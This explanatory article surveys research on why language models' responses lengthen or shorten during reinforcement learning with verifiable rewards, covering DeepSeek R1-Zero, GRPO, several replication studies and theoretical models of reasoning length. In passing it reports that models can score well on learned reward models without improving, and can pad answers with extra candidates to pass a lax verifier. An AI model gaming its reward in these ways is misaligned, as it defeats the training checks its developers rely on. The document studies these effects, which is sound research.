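# Response length growth during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

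## How are models trained on checkable answers, and what was seen to grow?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer is right. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, the responses grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands while accuracy rose, though the reward had no term for length.

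Researchers disagree about what the extra text is. It may be computation that hard problems require, a side effect of the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, or padding. Models that learn from human ratings also grow wordier, and one proposed reason is that raters miss mistakes in complicated answers. Whether that reason can also apply when a program checks only the final answer depends on how the reward for that answer affects the rest of the text.

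### From a reward to an update

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Generation stops at a special end token or at the token cap, the largest number of tokens a response may have in training. Because the draws are random, the same question produces different responses on different tries, some right and some wrong, and the training method depends on that variation.

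A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before its final answer, and response length counts the tokens of both. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined the traces of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, and found that they follow a regular order. The model defines the problem, breaks it into parts and reaches a first solution. It then reconsiders that solution, often several times, before giving its final answer, and this reconsideration accounts for much of the length.

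The verifier is the program that scores the response, without evaluating its reasoning. It extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one, or runs submitted code against tests, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Training then changes the model's parameters by a rule that researchers call the policy gradient. In words: make every token of a better-than-expected response more likely, and every token of a worse-than-expected response less likely. In symbols, simplified from the derivation by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*:

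$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *o* is a sampled response of |*o*| tokens, and π is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigned to the *t*-th token, given everything before it. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes that token more likely. The advantage *A* is how much better or worse the response scored than some baseline. Its sign determines whether the step makes the response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

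With a baseline of zero, a wrong answer would get no reward and cause no update. Subtracting a baseline lets wrong answers update the model too. The average direction of the update stays the same because the probabilities at each position sum to one, so a constant shift in the reward cancels out over many samples.

The verifier returns one number for the whole response, so in the simplest methods *A* is the same for every token. Training therefore reinforces an unnecessary remark in a correct response as much as a decisive step. Deciding which tokens deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and a reward for the final answer alone does not solve it.

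Training methods differ largely in where the baseline comes from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model answers one question four times and gets it right twice. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

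| Response | Length in tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Second | 900 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Third | 400 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1,200 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The lengths are invented and don't affect the last column. If only one of the four responses were right, it would get +1.73 and the three wrong ones −0.58 each, so a right response counts for more when right responses are rare in its group. If all four were right, or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response.

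The full GRPO objective also limits how much the model can gain from changing a token's probability in one round of updates, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. It measures this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities.

The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a learned value function. This is a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, that reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward to come. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on R1-Zero and R1, argues that long reasoning makes this prediction especially hard, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. The paper adds that PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalties add up over a long response and may keep length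 from growing. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead.

Training on human preferences can use the same updates but replace the verifier's 1 or 0 with a score from a reward model, another network trained to predict people's choices between responses. That score can depend on tone or length as well as correctness. It is also reliable only on text similar to the reward model's training data, and one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep responses close to such text. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty for rule-based verifiers, which don't have this problem.

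### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and applied GRPO without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another, but did not specify how to reason.

The reward had two rule-based parts. An accuracy reward checked the final answer against a reference, or ran the code against test cases. A format reward checked that the model put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this run because, in large-scale training, a model can find ways to score well on them without getting better at the task. It also left proofs out of the mathematics data because it needed answers that could be clearly checked.

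The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported a final accuracy of 71.0%.) As accuracy rose, the average response to the training questions grew longer. Other groups soon reproduced this combined increase in accuracy and length with other algorithms and models.

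On MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. Late in the run, most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on hard problems. Average response length cannot show whether responses grew only on those problems or on easy ones too, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

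DeepSeek interpreted the growth in response length as the model learning to use more thinking time, and described it as an intrinsic development rather than a result of external adjustments. If responses that re-check a step or try a second approach are correct more often, they get positive advantages more often, so training makes these behaviors more common without anyone instructing the model to use them.

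DeepSeek doubled the token cap from 32,768 to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point. A response that hits the cap is usually cut off before it gives an answer, so it receives no reward. The cap therefore penalizes length once responses come near it. Accuracy could have jumped because the model reasoned for longer, or because responses that used to be cut off could now finish. Only a parallel run under the old cap could distinguish these explanations. The growth before step 8,200 is better evidence of a spontaneous trend because the cap was constant.

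Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied a similar recipe in a much larger run, on a model with a trillion parameters. They started with a cap on response length of about 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps up to about 64,000. Length and reward again rose together. They also compared caps of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens on a smaller model. The larger cap made the average response nearly twice as long but improved the reward only marginally. This result may not hold in other set-ups, because the loss they used favours long responses.

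### The "aha moment"

The best-known R1-Zero trace comes from an intermediate version of the model. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts over from the original equation. DeepSeek interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned to give a problem more thought by re-evaluating its first approach.

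The company also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Responses had become many times longer by then, so the count alone does not show that these words became more frequent per token. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The cap doubled at about the same time, but it is unclear whether the two are related.

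Reflection also appeared before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. One possible source is the pretraining data, which DeepSeek says included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them on purpose. Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent, but Liu and colleagues found that in R1-Zero's responses, reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

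d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, put the idea to a larger test. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, saved them at regular intervals and collected more than a million traces. A judge model (a language model in the role of evaluator) marked the traces that abandon one approach for another midway. Only about 6% did, and the share did not grow with training.

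On mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of the traces with such a shift and in 33% of the rest. Some of that gap arises because hard problems lead to both shifts and wrong answers. Comparing traces on the same problem shrinks it from 18 points to about 8. Yet when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. Reconsidering can evidently help, even if spontaneous shifts in these models were mostly a sign that something was going wrong. These models are small, though, and were trained for at most 1,000 steps, with gains of 4 to 8 points in mathematics. R1-Zero is very different, so I would not extend the result to it.

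Other researchers explain the growth differently. Liu and colleagues trace part of it to the GRPO loss, which divides each response's update by its length and so penalizes long wrong answers less. Tang and colleagues describe a "length inertia", in which responses keep lengthening even on questions the model already answers correctly on the first try. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem has a best range of length for R1, beyond which accuracy falls, so part of the text may be overthinking, reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs in which the median response of two other models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, instead became shorter during training.

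## Does response length always grow under this training?

Responses usually get longer when training starts from a base model, which has only been pretrained, and uses mathematics problems that the model can sometimes solve. In other runs, length stayed level or fell, sometimes to almost nothing, often while accuracy improved.

### Growth in base models

In the broadest comparison, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the R1-Zero recipe to ten base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It used GRPO with the same settings for every model and about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Unlike DeepSeek, it gave no reward for format. Response length on six mathematics benchmarks rose in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 training steps, and its average accuracy rose from 11.3% to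 29.2%.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, was the exception. Its responses did not get notably longer, even though its average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.5%, the largest gain of the ten models.

Average length alone also cannot distinguish longer reasoning from runaway text. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked both the share of responses that hit the length limit and the average length of those that ended on their own. For most models, fewer than 5% hit the limit while the finished responses grew, so runaway text does not explain the growth. Many of Mistral-7B's responses, however, ran to the limit, and these were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Its average accuracy still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, mostly through gains on the grade-school problems.

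The Chinese company MiniMax relied on long responses at a much larger scale. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model of 456 billion parameters in two versions, with responses capped at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The 80,000-token version does better on complex mathematics and coding, but the 40,000-token version is an intermediate stage of its training, so the gain may come from the extra training as well as the higher cap. MiniMax also fine-tuned the model on examples of long, reflective reasoning before reinforcement learning, and used a model to assign rewards for some training problems that had no checkable answer. M1 is therefore weak evidence about whether a verifiable reward produces long reasoning by itself.

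### Runs in which responses got shorter

In the code-generation runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median response length of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training on 374 short Python problems, while their scores rose steeply. Both models' early responses were already long, with sometimes repetitive reasoning and paragraphs that began with "Alternatively" or "But wait". Some responses reached the 4,096-token cap before giving an answer.

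One likely reason is the reward, which gave −0.25 to a response without a code block and 0 to a program that failed every test. Running out of tokens was therefore the worst possible outcome. Length fell similarly when the experimenters reversed the test results for a random 10% of the groups. They kept the −0.25 penalty in those groups, so the incentive to finish remained. But they did not measure how many responses the cap cut off, so this explanation is plausible but untested on these runs.

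In models that answer questions about images, response length can both fall and rise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, trained the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B on questions about spatial relations, depth and counting, with a cap of 700 tokens. Responses first got shorter because training quickly suppressed the base model's tendency to write HTML code. They then got longer as accuracy rose.

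They also applied the algorithm to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already learned from examples how to follow requests. Its responses became much shorter at the start of training and stayed short. The remaining reasoning was generic. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Yet this version scored 66.0% on CV-Bench, compared with 59.5% for the trained base model, which gave longer responses. According to Zhou and colleagues, response length also fell in two other projects, R1-V and open-r1-multimodal, which started from instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL models.

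The most extreme decline is in audio. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 40,000 questions about sound clips. Under plain GRPO, with a reward for the right answer and a small one for the required tags, average response length held steady briefly and then fell to nearly zero over 400 steps. Accuracy on MMAU, a multiple-choice audio benchmark, still rose from 65.2% to 75.2%. The 1,024-token cap cannot explain why length kept falling once responses were far below it.

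The table puts these runs in order of the score before training.

| Model | Task | Score before and after | Response length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mathematics | 11.3% → 29.2% | About 300 → over 1,200 tokens | Zeng and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, base | Images | 31.4% → 59.5% | Brief drop, then growth | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 37.2% → 59.5% | No notable growth | Zeng and colleagues |
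| Qwen3 8B | Python | 0.49 → 0.88 | Fell | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, instruction-tuned | Images | 55.6% → 66.0% | Fell early, stayed short | Zhou and colleagues |
| GLM4 9B | Python | 0.61 → 0.88 | Fell | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | 65.2% → 75.2% | Fell to nearly zero | Yu and colleagues |

The Python scores are the average share of tests passed, less the penalties for missing code.

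### Which differences matter

These runs differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show what caused the difference in length. A few experiments changed one factor at a time.

**Difficulty.** Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on easy, medium and hard sets of equal size. On the hard set, Mistral-7B rarely found a right answer, and its responses became much longer with no gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, ended up with lower accuracy and shorter responses when trained on easier problems, and on the easiest set its responses got shorter during training. The change in length therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model, and length can rise because training is working or because it has failed.

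**Format rule.** The same group compared their plain reward with one that gave −1 to any response that didn't put its answer in a prescribed box. Llama-3.1-8B had trouble with the format. Its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and its training then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but its accuracy and response length both dropped later in training. A strict format rule can apparently make responses either longer or shorter.

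Before reinforcement learning, Mistral-24B received 0, 100 or 500 steps of fine-tuning on short worked solutions. The fine-tuned versions started out more accurate but reached lower peaks in both accuracy and length, and more fine-tuning lowered the peaks further. This fits the contrast between the two Qwen2-VL models, though that comparison is looser because instruction tuning changed the model in many ways, including its starting accuracy and writing habits.

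**Form of the reward.** Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, replaced the verifier with a score that the model computes from a known reference answer. After the model has written a trace *z* for a prompt *p*, the reward is the log-probability that it assigns to the reference answer *a\**:

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid p, z)$$

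With this reward, traces became shorter early in training in every setting. Their length later recovered on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but they stayed very short on tasks with long free-form answers. On the checkable problems, traces did not shorten this way when the reward was the ordinary 0-or-1 score or the plain probability of the reference answer.

Rewarding the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, rather than the probability itself, changes which traces count most. If a trace raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability increases by only 0.009, but its logarithm increases by 2.3. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the probability by 0.4 and its logarithm by only 0.59. A trace that makes the reference answer very improbable therefore gets a very low reward under the logarithm, and a short trace may be less likely to do this. This could be why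 the traces shrink at first, though the comparison of rewards does not establish it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues preserved the traces by rewarding length or by adding a KL penalty, but performance suffered.

In the audio experiment, Yu and colleagues also tried adding points to the reward from a judge model, which scored the reasoning against criteria such as whether it cited sounds present in the clip. With the same model and training algorithm, response length then grew without limit and became unstable. Longer traces can meet more criteria, so this reward indirectly favoured length.

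The controlled evidence on token caps comes from *Ring-Zero*, where a larger cap allowed much longer responses with little gain in reward. A low cap could also hide growth, but in the vision runs responses grew even below 700 tokens.

Starting length, type of task and number of steps only correlate with the outcome. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses started short and grew, while those of the two code models started long and shrank, which would fit a drift towards some middle length. The audio model does not fit this pattern, since its responses never settled at a middle length. An early drop can also reverse, as it did for the base vision model and for log-probability rewards on mathematics, so a temporary dip could look like a lasting decline if a run ends too soon. Responses can still grow in a short run, as DeepSeek-Math-7B's did in 80 steps.

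### Did training create the re-checking?

Whether response length grows depends on the base model. Zeng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label responses to olympiad problems for four behaviors: verifying a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. They preferred this to counting words such as "wait", which they found only weakly related to actual reflection.

Qwen2.5-7B and 32B often showed these behaviors before training, and training barely changed the rates. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of synthetic text in Qwen's pretraining data. As with DeepSeek-V3-Base, reflection in these models after training is poor evidence that training produced it. The strongest evidence of a real change comes from Mistral-24B, where verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and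 enumeration became three to four times as common.

Even in Mistral-24B, the behavior may have been present at a rate low enough to be reported as "nearly 0%". The update can only reinforce text that the model has sampled. Suppose one response in 500 re-checks its result, too few to stand out in an evaluation. With 8 responses to each of 8,000 problems, a single pass through the data would contain about 128 examples, and training could amplify them if they were correct more often than the other responses. But training did more than make easily found answers more frequent. On two competition benchmarks, the trained Mistral-24B still solved at least 13 percentage points more problems than the base model when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem.

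A detail of the update rule can affect whether rare reflection spreads. MiniMax first tried GRPO on its base model without the preliminary fine-tuning, and long reasoning failed to develop. The company traced this to clipping, GRPO's limit on changes to a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1% reaches the limit at 0.12%, while a token that starts at 90% can't rise enough to reach it, because 120% of 90% is more than 100%. Words such as "Wait" and "Recheck" were rare in this base model, so they hit the limit after the first update and dropped out of the rest. MiniMax used each batch of responses for 16 rounds of updates, so these words were excluded from most of the training on that batch. Its alternative, CISPO, keeps every token in the update and limits only the weight each one receives.

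Increases in reflection do not closely track gains in accuracy across models. In Mistral-24B, reflection rose from almost nothing and average accuracy went from 27.6% to 49.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, reflection hardly changed, yet accuracy went from 45.9% to 61.9%. In the models where reflection did increase, it rose with response length, partly because a longer response has more room for at least one check. The labels also record only whether a response contains a check, not whether the check corrected an error. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that traces with mid-trace shifts were less often correct, which is a reason not to assume that the checks corrected errors.

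### What shrinkage means for explanations of growth

The loss formula alone cannot easily explain these results. Zhou and colleagues used the same formula for both versions of their model, but responses grew longer in one and shorter in the other. Responses also got shorter in the code runs, which divided each response's update by its length, the feature that Liu and colleagues blame for growth. Zeng and colleagues removed that division, and responses still grew longer in nine of their ten models. The formula may still contribute, but its effect must depend on the model and the data.

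Some of the shrinkage is consistent with the idea that longer reasoning is useful computation. A competition problem may require many steps, whereas a model may recognise a sound or see which object is closer without writing anything. But if the extra text made no difference to the answer, a reward for correctness alone would neither encourage nor discourage it, and length should drift. In the audio run length fell almost to zero, so something must have pushed it down. The text may have made those answers worse, or the update may have favoured short correct responses for some other reason. Useful computation also does not explain why Mistral-7B wrote more and more on hard problems without getting better at them.

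The score before training separates the cases in the table fairly well. Length fell in the models that already got about half or more of their answers right, and grew most clearly in the model that got most of them wrong. The two Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B experiments on difficulty fit this pattern. This is only a correlation across a few studies with different tests. The base vision model's low initial score also partly reflects unusable answers, since it scored 0.2% on depth questions, far below chance. Still, both accounts could explain the pattern. A model that is usually right has less to gain from more reasoning, and a loss that treats long right answers differently from long wrong ones will push length up or down depending on how many of each there are.

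## Does a reward for correctness itself favour longer reasoning?

A reward for correctness favours longer reasoning only where the model is more likely to answer correctly when it writes more. Two equally accurate ways of responding earn the same average reward, even if one is much longer.

### Length as further attempts

The main argument for longer reasoning is that it gives a model more chances to be right. The model can re-check a step or try another method before committing to an answer.

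Suppose each attempt solves the problem with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and a solution stays in the response once the model has found it. After *n* attempts the chance of success is

$$P(n) = 1 - 0.7^n$$

which is 0.30 after one attempt, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten. Suppose also that the model cannot tell whether it has succeeded, so it has to choose the number of attempts without feedback. If attempts cost nothing, one more always helps, because the gain from each attempt shrinks but never reaches zero. If each attempt costs 0.01 of reward, the tenth is still worth making, since it adds 0.012 to the chance of success. The eleventh adds only 0.008, so the model should stop after ten.

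Longer reasoning increases the expected reward only if correct results are more likely than wrong ones to be kept as the final answer, because the verifier grades only that answer. If a model made ten attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of being right, and picked one at random, its chance of being right would still be 0.3. Correct results could be kept more often because re-checking tends to fix errors and leave correct steps alone, or because right answers agree with each other while wrong ones differ.

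*Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model on questions about images, points out that a model may raise its pass rate by listing more candidate answers in a longer response. A lax verifier would then give a higher reward even if the model interpreted the images no more accurately than before.

### When a further attempt can lose the answer

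Another attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models often continue past a correct intermediate result and sometimes abandon it, more often when they write a free-form answer than when they choose from a list.

One might expect this risk to create a best length, beyond which accuracy falls, but the risk alone is not enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, studied models that answer the same question over several rounds. If *A* is accuracy after round *t*, then

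$$A_t = CL \cdot A_{t-1} + CS \cdot (1 - A_{t-1})$$

where *CL* is the probability that a right answer stays right in the next round and *CS* the probability that a wrong one becomes right. If both are constant, accuracy approaches a ceiling of *CS* / (1 − *CL* + *CS*). With a 30% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 5% chance of losing a right one, the ceiling is 0.86. A model that starts below it gains from every further round, though less and less.

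The best response length is finite if each attempt carries a penalty, if the model never recovers a correct answer after losing it, or if it loses correct answers more often as the response grows. The table applies the same invented rates to four cases.

| Attempts | No loss | No loss, each attempt costs 0.01 | 5% loss, recoverable | 5% loss, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
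| 5 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The second column gives the chance of success minus the cost, and the others give the chance of success alone. When losses are permanent, six attempts are best. By the twentieth attempt, the model has usually found the answer and then discarded it.

The formula also implies that a model that starts above its ceiling becomes less accurate with every round. With the same rates, a model that is right 95% of the time on its first answer drops to 92% after one more round. This is one possible reason responses got shorter in models that already answered many questions correctly. But Yang and colleagues studied separate rounds in which the model received only its most recent answer, and they leave open whether the formula describes a single long trace.

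Errors can also accumulate from step to step. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, model a task of *T* operations that a language model splits into *N* steps:

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

The first factor is the chance of choosing the right sub-problem at a step, and the second is the chance of solving it. *M* measures the model's ability, and *C* and *α* are constants. More steps make each sub-problem easier, but every step has to be right, so the product is raised to a higher power. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as the number of steps, *N*, grows. The best number of steps is higher for harder tasks and lower for more capable models.

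Measurements on real models give a similar result. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length for each problem in a set of hard MATH problems. The most accurate solutions had 14 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for a 72-billion-parameter model. However, their formula has no separate term for a step that corrects an earlier one, so it leaves out the main benefit in the repeated-attempts argument.

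Wu and colleagues also derive what a reward for correctness does to length. They treat each number of steps as an option that the model chooses with probability π(*N*), controlled by a parameter θ for that option. If *J* is the model's current average accuracy, the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_N} = \pi(N)\,\bigl(A(N) - J\bigr)$$

Training makes a length more likely if responses of that length are more accurate than average, and with small enough updates it settles on the most accurate length. To test this, Wu and colleagues took a small model that had learned to solve addition problems in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps, using each equally often. Its accuracy was 96% with 5 steps and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning shifted it towards 5-step solutions, although nothing penalised length.

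The gradient does not favour responses for being short, although this effect has been called a "simplicity bias". If the 24-step solutions had been the most accurate, the same rule would have made responses longer.

### The claim that no finite length is optimal

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. According to their theorem, if the reward depends only on the outcome, no policy (the rule by which the model chooses what to write next) is optimal if its expected response length is finite. They say this holds for any training algorithm, base model and data, and is the reason reasoning models overthink.

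In their model, a problem requires *K* successes. At each step the policy looks at the trajectory so far and chooses one of three actions:

- ADVANCE attempts real progress and adds one success with probability *p*.
- IDLE adds text that makes no progress, such as a reformulation.
- STOP ends the trace and submits the answer.

The reward is 1 if the trace has at least *K* successes when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

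The proof starts from any policy with a finite expected length and constructs a better one. The new policy copies the old one, but where the old one would stop with fewer than *K* successes, it keeps advancing until it has *K*, so it succeeds with certainty. The old policy supposedly cannot succeed with certainty, because it makes a finite number *M* of attempts, and there is always a probability of (1 − *p*)^*M* that all of them fail.

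That last step contains an error, because the probability is correct only if the decision to stop does not depend on how the attempts went. The new policy cannot work without using its number of successes, so the other policies should be allowed to use that information too.

A policy that advances until it has *K* successes and then stops will always succeed, and it needs *K*/*p* attempts on average. At *p* = 0.3, that is 3.3 attempts for one success and 10 for three. Because the policy stops only after succeeding, the probability that all its attempts failed is zero when it stops, however many it made. The policy is optimal and has a finite expected length, so the theorem as stated is false.

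The proof's construction is another counterexample, because the new policy adds on average at most *K*/*p* attempts to a policy whose expected length was already finite.

Part of the result still holds if the policy cannot observe the outcomes of its attempts. It then always has some chance of stopping too early, and one more attempt always reduces that chance. But this means that no policy that stops is optimal. The chance of success can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, because the response must end before the verifier can grade it.

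Only the repeated-attempts example still suggests that a reward for correctness favours longer reasoning, and only when further attempts carry no penalty. It also requires a model that is unsure whether its answer is correct and never loses a right answer by continuing. Under a token cap, such a model should keep making attempts until it reaches the cap, but in most of the runs by Zeng and colleagues, fewer than 5% of responses reached it.

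Real models can partly distinguish their right results from their wrong ones. Suppose 30% of a model's first results are right, and its self-check passes 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. A result that passes once has an 80% chance of being right, so a second check is still useful. If the checks are independent, a result that passes three times has a 99.7% chance of being right, and a fourth check would find almost no remaining errors. In practice, a model may repeat the same oversight, so later checks help less than this calculation suggests. By this reasoning, a model that gets better at recognising its own right answers benefits less from writing long responses.

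### Favouring length and permitting it

Even where the repaired theorem applies, it gives a reason for more attempts at progress but not for idle text. In the model of Zhai and colleagues, a policy that reaches *K* successes and then idles for a thousand steps gets the same reward as one that stops as soon as it reaches *K*, so the reward neither favours nor penalises this padding.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, make this indifference precise. They introduce a discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward once for each additional token. If *p* is the probability of success and *L* the average length of a successful response, the expected reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

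$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

Ordinary training on a verifiable reward has γ = 1, so the term with *L* vanishes and the expected reward is the model's accuracy. If γ is slightly below 1, a policy with shorter responses has a higher expected reward than an equally accurate one with longer responses. Some length penalties use this principle.

With γ = 1, the reward does not favour a shorter response over a padded one, so a weak pressure from another source can determine the length. One such pressure is PPO's per-token KL penalty, which implicitly discourages longer responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for longer responses, partly to offset this penalty. The loss formula can also create a pressure on length.

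Useful attempts can look like padding in a finished trace. In the example with a success chance of 0.3, a model that always makes ten attempts will on average make 6.8 of them after it has already succeeded. Deleting those extra attempts from a correct trace would not change the answer. But there was no way to know in advance which attempts would be needed, and making all ten raised the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.97. Zhai and colleagues found a great deal of removable text in correct traces, but we cannot tell from that finding alone how much of it was padding rather than attempts that might have been needed.

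A reward for correctness can also favour shorter responses. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several completed responses by the same reasoning model to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the shortest response instead of a random one raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all the benchmarks, choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

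Short responses may be correct more often because the model found a working method right away, while long ones may be wrong because it could not find one. If so, cutting a long response short would not make it correct. Average length can still fall during training if correct responses tend to be short, because the update makes each correct response more likely as a whole, including its length.

When the reward was the log-probability of the reference answer, response length dropped early in training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this drop to the fact that longer traces tended to receive a lower reward at the start of training. When the reward was the plain probability, they found no correlation between length and reward at that stage, and length did not drop in the same way.

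### Does length raise the reward in trained models?

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, provides the best-known evidence that length itself drives improvement. It concludes that the gains from reinforcement learning come mainly from longer responses.

The analysis used a 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral had trained by reinforcement learning, with no earlier training on reasoning traces. Researchers computed the two directions in which the model's weights varied most across copies saved during training. They then shifted the final model's weights by different amounts along these directions and tested each altered model on 512 problems, with 16 responses per problem.

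Along one direction, which the researchers call the "length" direction, average length and average reward rose together until responses began to reach the length penalty and the token cap. With the penalty left out, reward grew roughly with the logarithm of length in a fit to altered models whose responses averaged between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added about as much reward as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

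The repeated-attempts argument can produce such a curve if problems differ enough in difficulty. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of three kinds of problem, which a single attempt solves with probability 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003. Average accuracy is then 0.11 after one attempt, 0.42 after ten, 0.74 after a hundred and 0.98 after a thousand, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar amount. However, other explanations could give the same shape, and the fit covers only about a fivefold range of length.

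The analysis does not show that length caused the reward to rise. The two directions came from the run's own checkpoints, and during that run the model became both more accurate and more verbose. Moving the weights back along this path undoes whatever training changed, including any improvement in the choice of method or in arithmetic. Length and reward would therefore change together even if the extra text contributed nothing. Isolating the effect of length would require changing it while keeping the model's other abilities fixed.

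The training set-up also encouraged longer responses. Mistral prompted the model to write "as casual and as long as you want" until it was confident of a correct answer. When training the larger model, Magistral Medium, the company twice raised the threshold for its length penalty, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then to 32,000 tokens, so that responses would keep growing.

On programming problems, response length grew more slowly when Mistral rewarded the share of tests passed than when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. This may be because partial credit leaves less to gain from another attempt at a complete solution, but Mistral did not test this explanation.

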